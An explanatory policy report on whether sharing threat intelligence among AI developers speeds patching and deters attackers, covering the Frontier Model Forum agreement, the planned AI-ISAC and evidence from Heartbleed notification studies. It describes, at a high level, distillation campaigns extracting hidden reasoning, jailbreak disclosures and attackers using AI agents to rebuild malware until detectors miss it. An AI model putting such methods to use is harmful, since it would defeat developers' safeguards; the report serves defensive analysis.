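# Does sharing threat intelligence between AI companies speed up patching and deter attackers?

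## What do AI companies share about threats, and what would it speed up?

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their targets that helps a defender act. Banks, power companies and software makers have exchanged it for decades, because the same attackers often use the same tools against several of them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, started later. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another.

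An attack on OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates what AI companies could share. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one pattern, and by 28 July, the day it stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had risen to 15,000. The users wanted the models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that this reasoning is a model's internal record of working through a task, and that it can help others reproduce the model's capabilities.

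This kind of copying is called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Below, the word refers only to distillation that breaks a provider's terms to copy its model's abilities. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, though Johnson notes that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for this.

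OpenAI also said that other companies' models have the same flaw and that it had told the Frontier Model Forum and similar groups about the incident. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, supports the first claim by showing that hidden reasoning could be recovered from a broad range of models and providers. So attackers who lost their access at OpenAI on 28 July could have tried a rival the next day, and a rival that hadn't been warned would have had to detect them on its own.

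People who favour sharing claim that a company warned of a flaw by a rival will fix it sooner, and that attackers will attempt less once they know that defenders warn one another. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, the warned company might fix the flaw within a day while the attackers continued elsewhere.

### What the companies pass on

The smallest useful item to share is an indicator, a technical trace of an attack such as an internet address, a file fingerprint or an account pattern. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single prompt from these accounts could look harmless, but Anthropic
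detected the campaigns from repetition across hundreds of accounts, together with matching internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and could confirm the identification. Anthropic shares such indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in an AI model that an attacker can use. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum counts jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities its members may share. Members also share information about threats, including indicators, and about what the Forum calls capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

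A patch is a change that removes or blocks a vulnerability. For an AI model, a patch may be retraining, a new filter or a rule about accounts.

An attacker can abandon an internet address or account in minutes, leaving that indicator of little use, while a vulnerability stays usable until somebody patches it. The claim that sharing speeds up patching rests mostly on information about vulnerabilities, because a list of bad accounts helps the recipient block attackers but doesn't help it fix flaws.

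Sharing threat intelligence can help only if AI companies face the same attackers, and there is fairly good evidence that they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use several AI models for one purpose. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* describes a memo of 12 February 2026 in which OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was exploiting its models. Anthropic named DeepSeek in its own accusations eleven days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April the three companies were using the Forum to exchange information about such attempts.

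The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation went further in September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), named six Chinese companies and described campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the models of four competing US developers. The agencies wrote that the campaigns' operators deliberately spread their activity over several providers so that no single one could detect it, and they recommended that developers, cloud platforms and resellers correlate what they see. All of these accusers have a commercial or national interest in the matter, and their accounts are better evidence that the targets overlap than that sharing information helps to stop the campaigns.

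### Where the time goes

The exposure window is the time from when a flaw can first be exploited until the fix is in place. It has five stages:

1. Discovery: a defender notices the flaw, or notices somebody using it.
2. Sharing: the information reaches an organisation that can act on it.
3. Checking: that organisation reproduces the problem and decides whether its own product has it.
4. Repair: engineers build a fix and test it.
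5. Deployment: the fix reaches the systems that need it.

Sharing directly affects only how threats are discovered and how quickly the information is passed on. The recipient learns of a threat that another organisation has found, and a good channel keeps the sharing delay short. This delay is the time from one organisation's discovery until another can act on the information. The recipient must still find out whether the report applies to its product, write a fix and deploy it.

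In the July case, OpenAI published its account on 30 September, 64 days after it stopped the campaign on 28 July. If a rival had the same flaw and learned of it only from that account, a private warning on 28 July would have let it start checking 64 days earlier. The time saved would be less if the rival would have found the flaw anyway, which was quite possible, since outside researchers reported a similar one to OpenAI in August. Johnson gives no date for OpenAI's message to the Forum, so the actual time saved, if any, is unknown.

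Sharing also affects the later stages indirectly. A report that includes a working demonstration makes checking quicker, and one that includes a tested fix may shorten the repair. Poor reports slow these stages down. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague mandates lead to over-sharing, which burdens recipients with information that lacks context or clear relevance.

The benefit of sharing also depends heavily on when the first company shares. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its team's steps as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The steps may not always happen in that order, and a team can send an early warning while it is still investigating. But if the team does follow that order, rival companies hear about an attack only after it has tried to identify the attacker, banned the accounts and improved its own safeguards.

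#### Hosted models and installed software

Deployment is where AI models differ most from ordinary software. Most people reach a frontier model over the internet, on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, so the provider can change it once for every user. After the July campaign OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, monitored its network more widely and corrected the bug behind the leak. None of its customers had to install anything. (A model whose weights anyone can download is another matter, because the developer has no way to change the copies that people already hold.)

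After the maker of installed software releases a patch, thousands of operators, from hospitals to small shops, must each apply it, and attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes opportunistic criminals as racing to exploit flaws that already have a patch before slower operators install it. Warning the maker a week earlier may therefore bring the patch forward by a week without shortening the longest stage, in which operators install it.

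Banning accounts takes little time, but changing how a hosted model behaves can take much longer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes defences that combine model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Some of these can be changed faster than others. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives results from the company's internal tests. Attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These are averages, so they cannot show how the July method would have fared. Still, OpenAI had shut down the campaign well before it released GPT-6 Astra, which failed more than half of such tests, and the large improvement came with a new model version. Repair is therefore likely to be the slow stage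 for a hosted model, and a warning from a rival shortens it only indirectly.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Discussions of AI incidents often run together three activities that the Frontier Model Forum's brief separates. The table gives its distinctions in condensed form.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
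| Direction | Between many parties | Usually from a company to an authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

OpenAI's bans and bug fix were incident response, and its message to the Frontier Model Forum was information sharing. Incident reporting would have meant formally notifying a government body, normally because a law or an order required it. The Forum stated in slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

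A report to a regulator may serve oversight well without helping a rival patch the same flaw sooner, unless the regulator passes the warning on. Reporting rules also have thresholds, and many useful signals fall below them. The Forum's brief recommends voluntary sharing as the better route for anomalies, near-misses and false positives. For example, a company whose filter catches an attempted jailbreak has no harm to report, but another company's filter might have missed it.

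Information about threats and flaws can reach the people who need it in several ways. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, so that a fix can be ready before the flaw is public. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body through which companies in an industry exchange threat intelligence. A clearinghouse collects vulnerability reports, checks them, removes duplicates and sends them to those who can fix the flaws.

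A disclosure from the spring of 2026 illustrates the work that a clearinghouse might save. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how researchers reported a jailbreak technique to three developers. They wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on 20 May, and also emailed individual researchers at addresses listed on the company's papers. For OpenAI, they filled in a content-report form and sent the support staff a transcript. For Google, they twice used the reporting function inside Gemini, the company's chatbot. They used at least five routes in all, some of them built for complaints from ordinary users. With a single intake point, the finding could have gone to all three companies on the same day in April, though the companies' engineers would not have worked any faster.

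### Deterrence, and attackers who move

Defenders can deter attacks by denial, which means making them less likely to succeed or more demanding of money or effort, or by punishment, which means threatening the attacker with a penalty. Shared intelligence could in principle support both. A developer that receives indicators from a rival can block the attacker's accounts before they have extracted much. The three US agencies also advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the stolen material is worth less. Punishment requires identifying the attacker. Pooled evidence may help with that, as it did in some of Anthropic's cases, but somebody must then be able and willing to penalize a company or spy service abroad.

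The main difficulty for both is displacement, in which attackers move to another target, service or method instead of stopping. The agencies describe distillers whose systems automatically switch to a different access route when a provider blocks one. Anthropic had similar trouble with the resellers that give distillers access to Claude. When it banned a reseller's account, a new one replaced it, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This was not strictly displacement, because MiniMax was moving to a better target rather than avoiding a defence, but it shows how quickly an attacker can change targets.

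Attackers can change their methods as fast as their targets. Anthropic's September report describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the software until it went undetected. Defenders used to rely on each new detection making more work for the attacker. Anthropic suggests that capable attackers may now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can produce them. An indicator that takes a week to get through a committee would be of little use against such a group.

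### What would count as evidence

To test whether sharing speeds up patching, researchers can compare repair times with and without it. Ideally, they would warn a randomly chosen half of the affected companies about a flaw and leave the other half to find it, but that is hard to defend when the flaw is dangerous. Most real comparisons are weaker and can overstate the effect of sharing. Companies that join sharing schemes may have larger security teams and would patch quickly anyway. Severe flaws are also more likely both to prompt a warning and to get urgent attention.

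Patching time should be measured from when the first defender discovers the flaw to when a fix withstands a fresh attempt at the same attack. Measuring from when a company receives a report leaves out the delay that sharing is supposed to cut. A company that heard after two months and patched in three days would then look better than one that heard at once and took a week. The fix needs a fresh test because a filter that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may let another through.

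Measuring deterrence requires comparing attack rates before and after sharing begins, and these are harder to interpret than repair times. The rates have to count all attempts, because attackers who try as often as before but fail more have not been deterred. Sharing also helps companies recognise attacks they would have missed, so recorded attempts could rise in the first months even if the true number fell. A fall at one company proves little until someone checks whether the attackers have moved elsewhere or changed their approach. This means counting attempts at other developers, at cloud platforms and resellers, and at services outside the sharing arrangement, and looking for the same actors returning with new accounts or a different method.

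## Which sharing arrangements exist among frontier AI developers?

Six American companies have a standing agreement to share threat intelligence about frontier AI: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed it through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that OpenAI alerted after the July attack. The US government has planned a second body, an ISAC for AI, but there is no public sign that it has opened. Companies can also follow voluntary guidance from CISA, and many have signed public pledges that are partly about security.

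### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to create secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (28 March 2025), all six companies signed an agreement to share information after about a year of preparation. During that time, the Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle what they could share and what legal protection they needed.

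Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies about several jailbreak methods that Anthropic published and reports that OpenAI published on malicious users it had caught. These notifications shortened the sharing delay only if they came before publication, and the Forum doesn't say whether they did. The agreement goes further by letting members exchange confidential material.

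The information members share through the Frontier Model Forum must concern a vulnerability, a threat or a capability of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The Forum uses "threats" to mean only threats of unauthorised access to a frontier model or manipulation of it. Capabilities of concern include a model's ability to act autonomously.

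A distillation campaign fits that definition, and members have used the Forum against such campaigns. The definition fits less well when a gang pays for an ordinary account and has a chatbot write phishing emails, since the gang is attacking someone other than the developer. A member could still share the case if it revealed a jailbreak or a dangerous capability. But much everyday crime committed with AI seems to fall outside the agreement, even though one gang may hold accounts with several developers.

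The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It argues that a short list of serious risks brings together the teams who work on them, and that these teams will keep taking part if what they receive is useful.

The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information. The table sorts these uses by the stage of the exposure window they could shorten.

| Stage | Permitted uses |
|---|---|
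| Discovery | Improving threat detection; monitoring for unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Checking | Looking for the same flaw in one's own systems; designing safety tests, including mock attacks |
| Repair | Strengthening safeguards; training models to close known safety gaps; planning incident response |
| Longer-term work | Safety research; internal safety policies |

A company that receives a warning can therefore do everything patching requires. It may not use a rival's information to build a better product, and most of the nine permitted uses are explicitly limited to safety or security. The limit matters because a collection of successful jailbreaks also shows how a rival's safeguards work, and a report on a dangerous capability may show what the rival's next model can do. The Forum doesn't explain how anyone would detect a violation. That could be difficult, since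 a company that trains its model on shared examples may learn things that also help its ordinary products.

The Forum says it has built a legal and technical "architecture" that protects intellectual property and keeps the exchange within antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another. It hasn't described how this architecture works. In June 2026, its executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that companies still need clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The members' lawyers have evidently allowed some sharing, but they may still be advising caution in the cases where rivals have the most to tell one another.

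The agreement is also voluntary. The Forum mentions no duty to report an attack and no deadline for reporting one. A member that discovers a flaw common to all six companies may warn the others immediately, wait until its own model is safe, or not tell them at all.

### What the Forum reports about results

In February 2026, nearly eleven months after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information. The shared material included security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the Forum said it had supported the companies' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests that could come from a researcher or an attacker, such as questions about viruses or network security.

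In May the Frontier Model Forum made a stronger claim, that the shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example. An improvement could be a patched jailbreak, but it could also be a revised test or a new internal policy, since the agreement allows for all three. In June Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had successfully established its sharing mechanism, and referred members to the February update for details.

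None of these accounts contains a number that bears on speed. The Forum has not published:

- how many warnings members have sent, or how many of the six have sent any;
- how long a member typically waits between discovering a flaw and sharing it;
- how often a recipient found the same flaw in its own model;
- how long recipients took to repair it, or whether the repair held;
- how repair times compare with those for flaws that nobody shared;
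- any assessment by an outsider with access to the records.

Secrecy accounts for part of this. A description of an unpatched jailbreak would help attackers, and a company might not want customers to learn how often its safeguards fail. But the Forum could publish a yearly count or a median delay for all six companies together without describing any jailbreak or revealing any one company's failure rate. Even one old case would be informative if it included the dates when a member found a jailbreak, told the others and learned that they had blocked it.

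Another reason for caution is that the Frontier Model Forum is reporting on a scheme run for the companies that fund it. According to its *Membership* page, each member must support the Forum's safety work financially for at least three years. The Forum's statements are reasonable evidence that a channel exists and that useful material has passed through it, but they can't show whether any company patched sooner than it would have without the warning.

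### Companies outside the agreement

The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still "working to expand" the scheme. In June, Meserole described the agreement as one among the Forum's members and named the same six. In September, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no pilot launch and no new update on sharing. The pilot may have begun, but the Forum doesn't appear to have announced it.

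A company could instead apply to join the Forum, but it must prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish its guidelines for managing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. These conditions give members some assurance about who will see the jailbreaks they share. They also exclude companies with weaker safety practices, which may be the ones that most need a warning.

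xAI, the developer of Grok, is the most notable company outside the Forum. The US agencies' September advisory listed Grok among the targets of distillation, alongside three models whose developers are members. If those developers warn one another and block an attacker, the attacker can move to Grok, and xAI will have no warning from the Forum. xAI may still get a warning from the government or from a competitor that volunteers one.

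Chinese developers are also outside the Forum, and admitting them would be awkward while members accuse several of them of distillation. But some jailbreaks work on many companies' models, and members cannot use the Forum's channel to tell a Chinese developer about one.

A different group of companies formed around the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, counted more than 30 members. According to Sweezy (2026), in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*, they include Microsoft, IBM and Dell, and their stated aim is to build open defensive tools. A shared tool can help a company detect attacks, but the company won't learn from it that a particular attacker hit a competitor yesterday. The Forum's announcement restricted its sharing to member firms, which could keep Microsoft, a member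 of both groups, from passing the Forum's information to the alliance.

### The plan for an AI-ISAC

Government agencies aren't parties to the Forum's agreement, though they hold information that no AI company has, such as intelligence on which foreign service is behind an attack. Meserole noted that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. As with reports to a regulator, a warning sent this way reaches competitors only if officials pass it on.

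In January 2025, CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, an early attempt at broader sharing. The playbook explains how companies that build, supply or use AI can report incidents and vulnerabilities to the agency, and what the agency may do with a report. About 150 specialists from government, industry and abroad helped shape it in two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined attack. Microsoft hosted one, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the other. Following the playbook is voluntary, and its publication doesn't show that companies have used it.

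Six months later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security (CISA's parent department) together with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology, since existing ones each serve a sector such as finance or water.

By 3 February 2026 the plan had become a draft memo. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, who called the memo "pre-decisional" and said that officials were still considering several options. Andersen had no launch date. The government didn't want to set up a body too similar to what companies already had. The Forum's agreement was then ten months old. Cybersecurity Dive also reported a concern from the same event that a poorly designed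 centre would lead the industry to build a parallel one later.

By early December, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan, there was still no public sign that the AI-ISAC had launched. CISA's role in the government's AI work has also become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reported in November that public discussion of the new White House task force on AI had left the agency out, and that experts thought the group could struggle without CISA. The government has also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats, which may take over some of the work intended for the AI-ISAC.

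#### Whom the centre would serve

The Action Plan refers to sharing information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", meaning services such as power, water and health care. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, read this as a centre for organisations that use AI, and object that it leaves out the companies that build AI. Such a centre might warn hospitals about a flaw in a chatbot they had installed, but it wouldn't necessarily tell Google that somebody was poisoning the public data that OpenAI's models learn from, even though Google may train on the same data.

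Banerjee and Aarne propose an information-sharing centre whose members would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the large data-centre operators and four US security and intelligence bodies. The agencies would supply profiles of attackers, evidence linking attacks to particular adversaries, and alerts about operations in progress. The companies would supply incident reports, technical details of new attacks and early signs of coordinated campaigns. Banerjee and Aarne also want explicit legal protection for sharing information about attacks specific to machine learning, since existing antitrust exemptions may not cover it.

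The Action Plan's wording supports their reading, but officials may since have moved towards their position. In February, Cybersecurity Dive described the planned body as a centre "for the AI industry" that would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats. The objection would also be much weaker if the government classed AI itself as critical infrastructure, because developers would then belong to one of the sectors the Action Plan refers to. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that recommends this, with CISA as the lead agency.

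#### Whether AI needs a new body at all

Meserole advised Congress against creating entirely new channels, arguing that strengthening the ones companies already trust would be faster and more effective. The AI-ISAC's slow progress somewhat supports this view. The Forum signed its agreement after about a year of preparation, while the government spent more than half a year on a memo it had not yet approved.

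Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, reach a different conclusion and recommend a dedicated organisation, either an AI-ISAC or something equivalent. They credit the Forum with some coordination but find gaps in who takes part, how deeply it covers security, and structured day-to-day sharing. They interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society, held a workshop, and ranked possible projects with the help of more than 20 experts. Better sharing of information and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

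They argue in part that a few companies hold most of the knowledge about attacks on frontier models, and that a flaw discovered today may no longer matter in a few months, once developers have replaced the model. In another industry, a warning might still be useful after a year. But they also warn that a central body would store its members' most sensitive information, and if someone stole it, everyone could be worse off than if they had never shared.

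Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Meserole runs the main existing channel, and three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The experts' ranking shows what informed people want, which is weaker evidence than a record of what sharing has achieved.

The disagreement is largely about coverage. If most of the benefit comes from a few developers warning one another quickly, expanding the Frontier Model Forum would be easier. A wider body is more attractive if the Forum mainly lacks government intelligence and companies such as xAI. But the Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to regulators, and they might be similarly reluctant to share with a body that includes the FBI. Banerjee and Aarne point to existing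 programmes in finance and the defence industry as models to learn from.

### Pledges to share information

Sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, well before the Forum's agreement. They promised, among other things, to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met them in its own public disclosures up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Four of the 30 indicators concerned information sharing.

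| Indicator | Companies credited, of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part in a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 | 100% |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| Takes part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 | 12.5% |

The companies averaged 53% across the four indicators, about the same as their average for all the commitments. All sixteen earned the perfect score in the first row by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, but Wang and colleagues weren't sure that any information about risks was shared there. The two companies in the last row are OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreements giving the institute direct access to their models for risk assessments.

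A company scored zero whenever the researchers found no public evidence, so the results reflect what companies disclosed as well as what they did. A company that regularly warned its rivals in private would have received no credit. The companies had never promised to publish details of their sharing, and some of those details belong to whoever sent them.

The study's scores can also be too generous to the companies. Wang and colleagues awarded the third indicator largely for membership of the Forum, whose members didn't sign their sharing agreement until three months after the study's evidence cutoff. The credit therefore shows that a company belonged to a suitable body, but not how much that body was passing on. Some of these scores would probably be higher today, but a repeat of the study would have the same problem because the Forum publishes so little about what its members exchange.

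Later pledges have added little on this point. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes the companies as policing themselves under it. In December, Reuters reported the accord's first deadlines, which are for internal safety teams and outside auditors. Auditors could eventually examine how fast a company passes on warnings, but neither measure requires it to send any. It is unclear whether the accord separately requires companies to share threat intelligence.

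More than 100 organisations signed an open letter on cyber defence on 27 August 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, banks, payment companies and security firms. The signatories urge every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses now, while defenders can still use AI to get ahead of attackers (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). They ask governments to coordinate across borders, fund the protection of essential services and impose consequences on attackers.

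The letter's signatories ask frontier AI companies for responsible access to their models, for funding, training and support, and for AI agents whose actions people can trace. Otto reports no commitment by the signatories to share threat intelligence. An AI company could meet all of these requests without warning competitors about attacks.

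## Does a warning from outside make an organisation fix a flaw sooner?

Outside warnings tend to make organisations act sooner, though often only slightly. The best evidence comes from ordinary software, because the Frontier Model Forum has published no repair times. Researchers have warned some owners of vulnerable systems and compared them with owners they did not warn, and security firms have timed repairs after public alerts. Many warnings never reach anyone who can act on them, and those that do make little difference when the repair itself takes six weeks.

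### How much time a warning can save

A company can start work on a flaw when it finds the flaw itself or when a warning arrives, whichever comes first. Counting from the day attackers can first exploit the flaw, its time to protection is

*T* = min(*D*, *E* + *s*) + *R*

where *D* is the time until the company discovers the flaw itself, *E* is the time until anyone else first discovers it, *s* is the sharing delay, and *R* is the total time for checking, repair and deployment. "Min" means the smaller of the two values in brackets. Without sharing, the time to protection is simply *D* + *R*.

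Suppose *n* companies have the same flaw and search for it independently. Each takes *m* days on average to find it, and its chance of success on a given day doesn't depend on how long it has searched (an exponential distribution). Together, the companies are about *n* times as likely to find the flaw on a given day as one company alone, so the first discovery comes after *m*/*n* days on average.

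For the first *s* days no warning can have arrived, and each company depends on its own search. After that, it benefits from everyone's. Its average wait before it can start work is

*m*(1 − e^(−*s*/*m*)) + (*m*/*n*)e^(−*s*/*m*)

The table applies this to five companies with a sharing delay of three days.

| | Slow discovery | Slow repair |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for one company to discover the flaw | 50 days | 5 days |
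| Checking, repair and deployment | 7 days | 43 days |
| Average time to protection without sharing | 57 days | 48 days |
| Average time until the first of the five discovers it | 10 days | 1 day |
| Average time to protection with sharing | about 19 days | about 46 days |

Sharing saves 38 days in the first case and two in the second. Faster sharing would hardly help in the second case, because even an instant warning would only bring the average down to 44 days. More than half the time, the company would have found the flaw before a warning could reach it. In the first case, even a slow warning is valuable. If it took 30 days to arrive, the average would still fall from 57 days to about 35.

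#### When discoveries aren't independent

AI companies probably don't search for flaws independently, because they read the same research and use similar testing methods. One published paper could alert all of them to a flaw on the same day, and sharing would then save no time. If all the companies found half of the flaws at the same time and the other half independently, the average in the first case would rise from 19 days to about 38. The flaw behind the July distillation campaign may have been partly of this kind, because outside researchers reported a similar one to OpenAI within weeks.

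Sharing can be more valuable than the calculation suggests if attackers turn to a second company only after the first has blocked them. The second company can't detect the campaign until it arrives, but a warning could reach it before then.

Companies also differ in how quickly they find flaws. Suppose one company takes 10 days on average to find a flaw and four others take 100 days each. If warnings take three days to pass on, sharing cuts the average wait from 100 days to about 10 for the four slower companies, but only from 10 days to about 8 for the fastest. The company that finds flaws fastest therefore benefits least from sharing, which may affect its willingness to share.

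The calculation also uses the same *R* with or without a warning. In practice, an alarming warning may persuade managers to move engineers onto the problem, or nobody may read it.

### Warnings to the owners of vulnerable systems

Security researchers distinguish two kinds of warning. In disclosure, the finder of a new flaw tells those who can fix it, usually starting with the product's maker. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) uses "notification" to mean telling the people responsible for existing systems that those systems still have a known flaw. Most of the controlled experiments are on notification, because researchers can scan the internet for vulnerable systems, contact some of the owners, and scan again to see who has patched.

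#### The Heartbleed experiment

Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, allowed attackers to extract secret keys from web servers. It became public on 7 April 2014. On 24 April, researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines that were still vulnerable. More than half were embedded devices, which the researchers excluded because administrators probably could not patch many of them. They then found about 4,600 contact addresses for the remaining machines.

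They split these contacts at random into two groups. On 28 April, the first group received emails that listed their vulnerable machines, explained the flaw and linked to a repair guide. The second group received the same email on 7 May and served as a control group until then. In the meantime, the researchers rescanned all the machines every eight hours.

| Share of contacts that had begun to patch | Warned on 28 April | Not yet warned |
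|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| After eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The difference after eight days was 12.7 percentage points, so the email prompted roughly one contact in eight to start patching by then. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, differences in the size or skill of security teams are unlikely to explain the gap.

The second group caught up after it received its email. In both groups, the share that had begun to patch levelled off at about 57% within a couple of weeks of the warning. The emails clearly brought patching forward, but it is unknown whether they also persuaded people who would otherwise never have patched, because no unwarned group remained for comparison after 7 May.

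The study counted a contact as having patched once it had fixed a single machine on its list, which is a generous measure. A fix could also be incomplete. Heartbleed could expose a site's secret key, so a careful owner would both patch the software and replace the site's certificate, the file that proves its identity to visitors. The team checked the popular websites that were vulnerable on 9 April. About 73% of the vulnerable machines had a patch within a month, but only about 10% of the sites had replaced their certificates. Of those, 14% reused the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection.

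The emails also came late. In traffic records from four networks, the researchers found no attacks before the flaw became public, but they found the first attempt less than 22 hours afterwards. By the time the first emails went out, attackers had been trying to exploit Heartbleed for almost three weeks, and the flaw had received wide publicity. The experiment therefore tested the effect of telling owners that their own machines still had the flaw, not the effect of early news about an unknown flaw.

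More than 77% of the contacts never answered, but 59% of those had done some patching within three weeks. A sender therefore can't judge the effect of a warning from the replies. The same may be true between AI companies, because the lawyers of a company that receives a warning might prefer it not to tell a rival that it has blocked a jailbreak.

#### Why later campaigns did worse

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, studied which communication channels could be used to warn thousands of website owners and whether the warnings would make any difference. They compared warned sites with a control group, using a data set of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. The improvement among warned sites was statistically significant but marginal, and 74.5% of the web applications were still exploitable after a month.

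The main problem was delivering the warnings. *Hey, You Have a Problem* reports that only 2,064 of the 35,832 warnings sent (5.8%) reached their recipients. Owners of vulnerable sites who read the warning fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. That works out at roughly 830 repairs, or 2.3% of the warnings sent, and some of those owners would have patched anyway. Yet about a quarter of the applications were no longer exploitable by the end of the month, so most repairs must have had other causes.

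Other researchers have studied what makes a warning effective. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of parties about security problems in their networks to learn which features of a warning matter most. Because too few warnings reach their recipients, Stock (2018), in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, tried different formats and tones, as well as channels that take the sender more effort. The trial included 14,815 popular domains with well-known flaws in WordPress, a common program for building websites.

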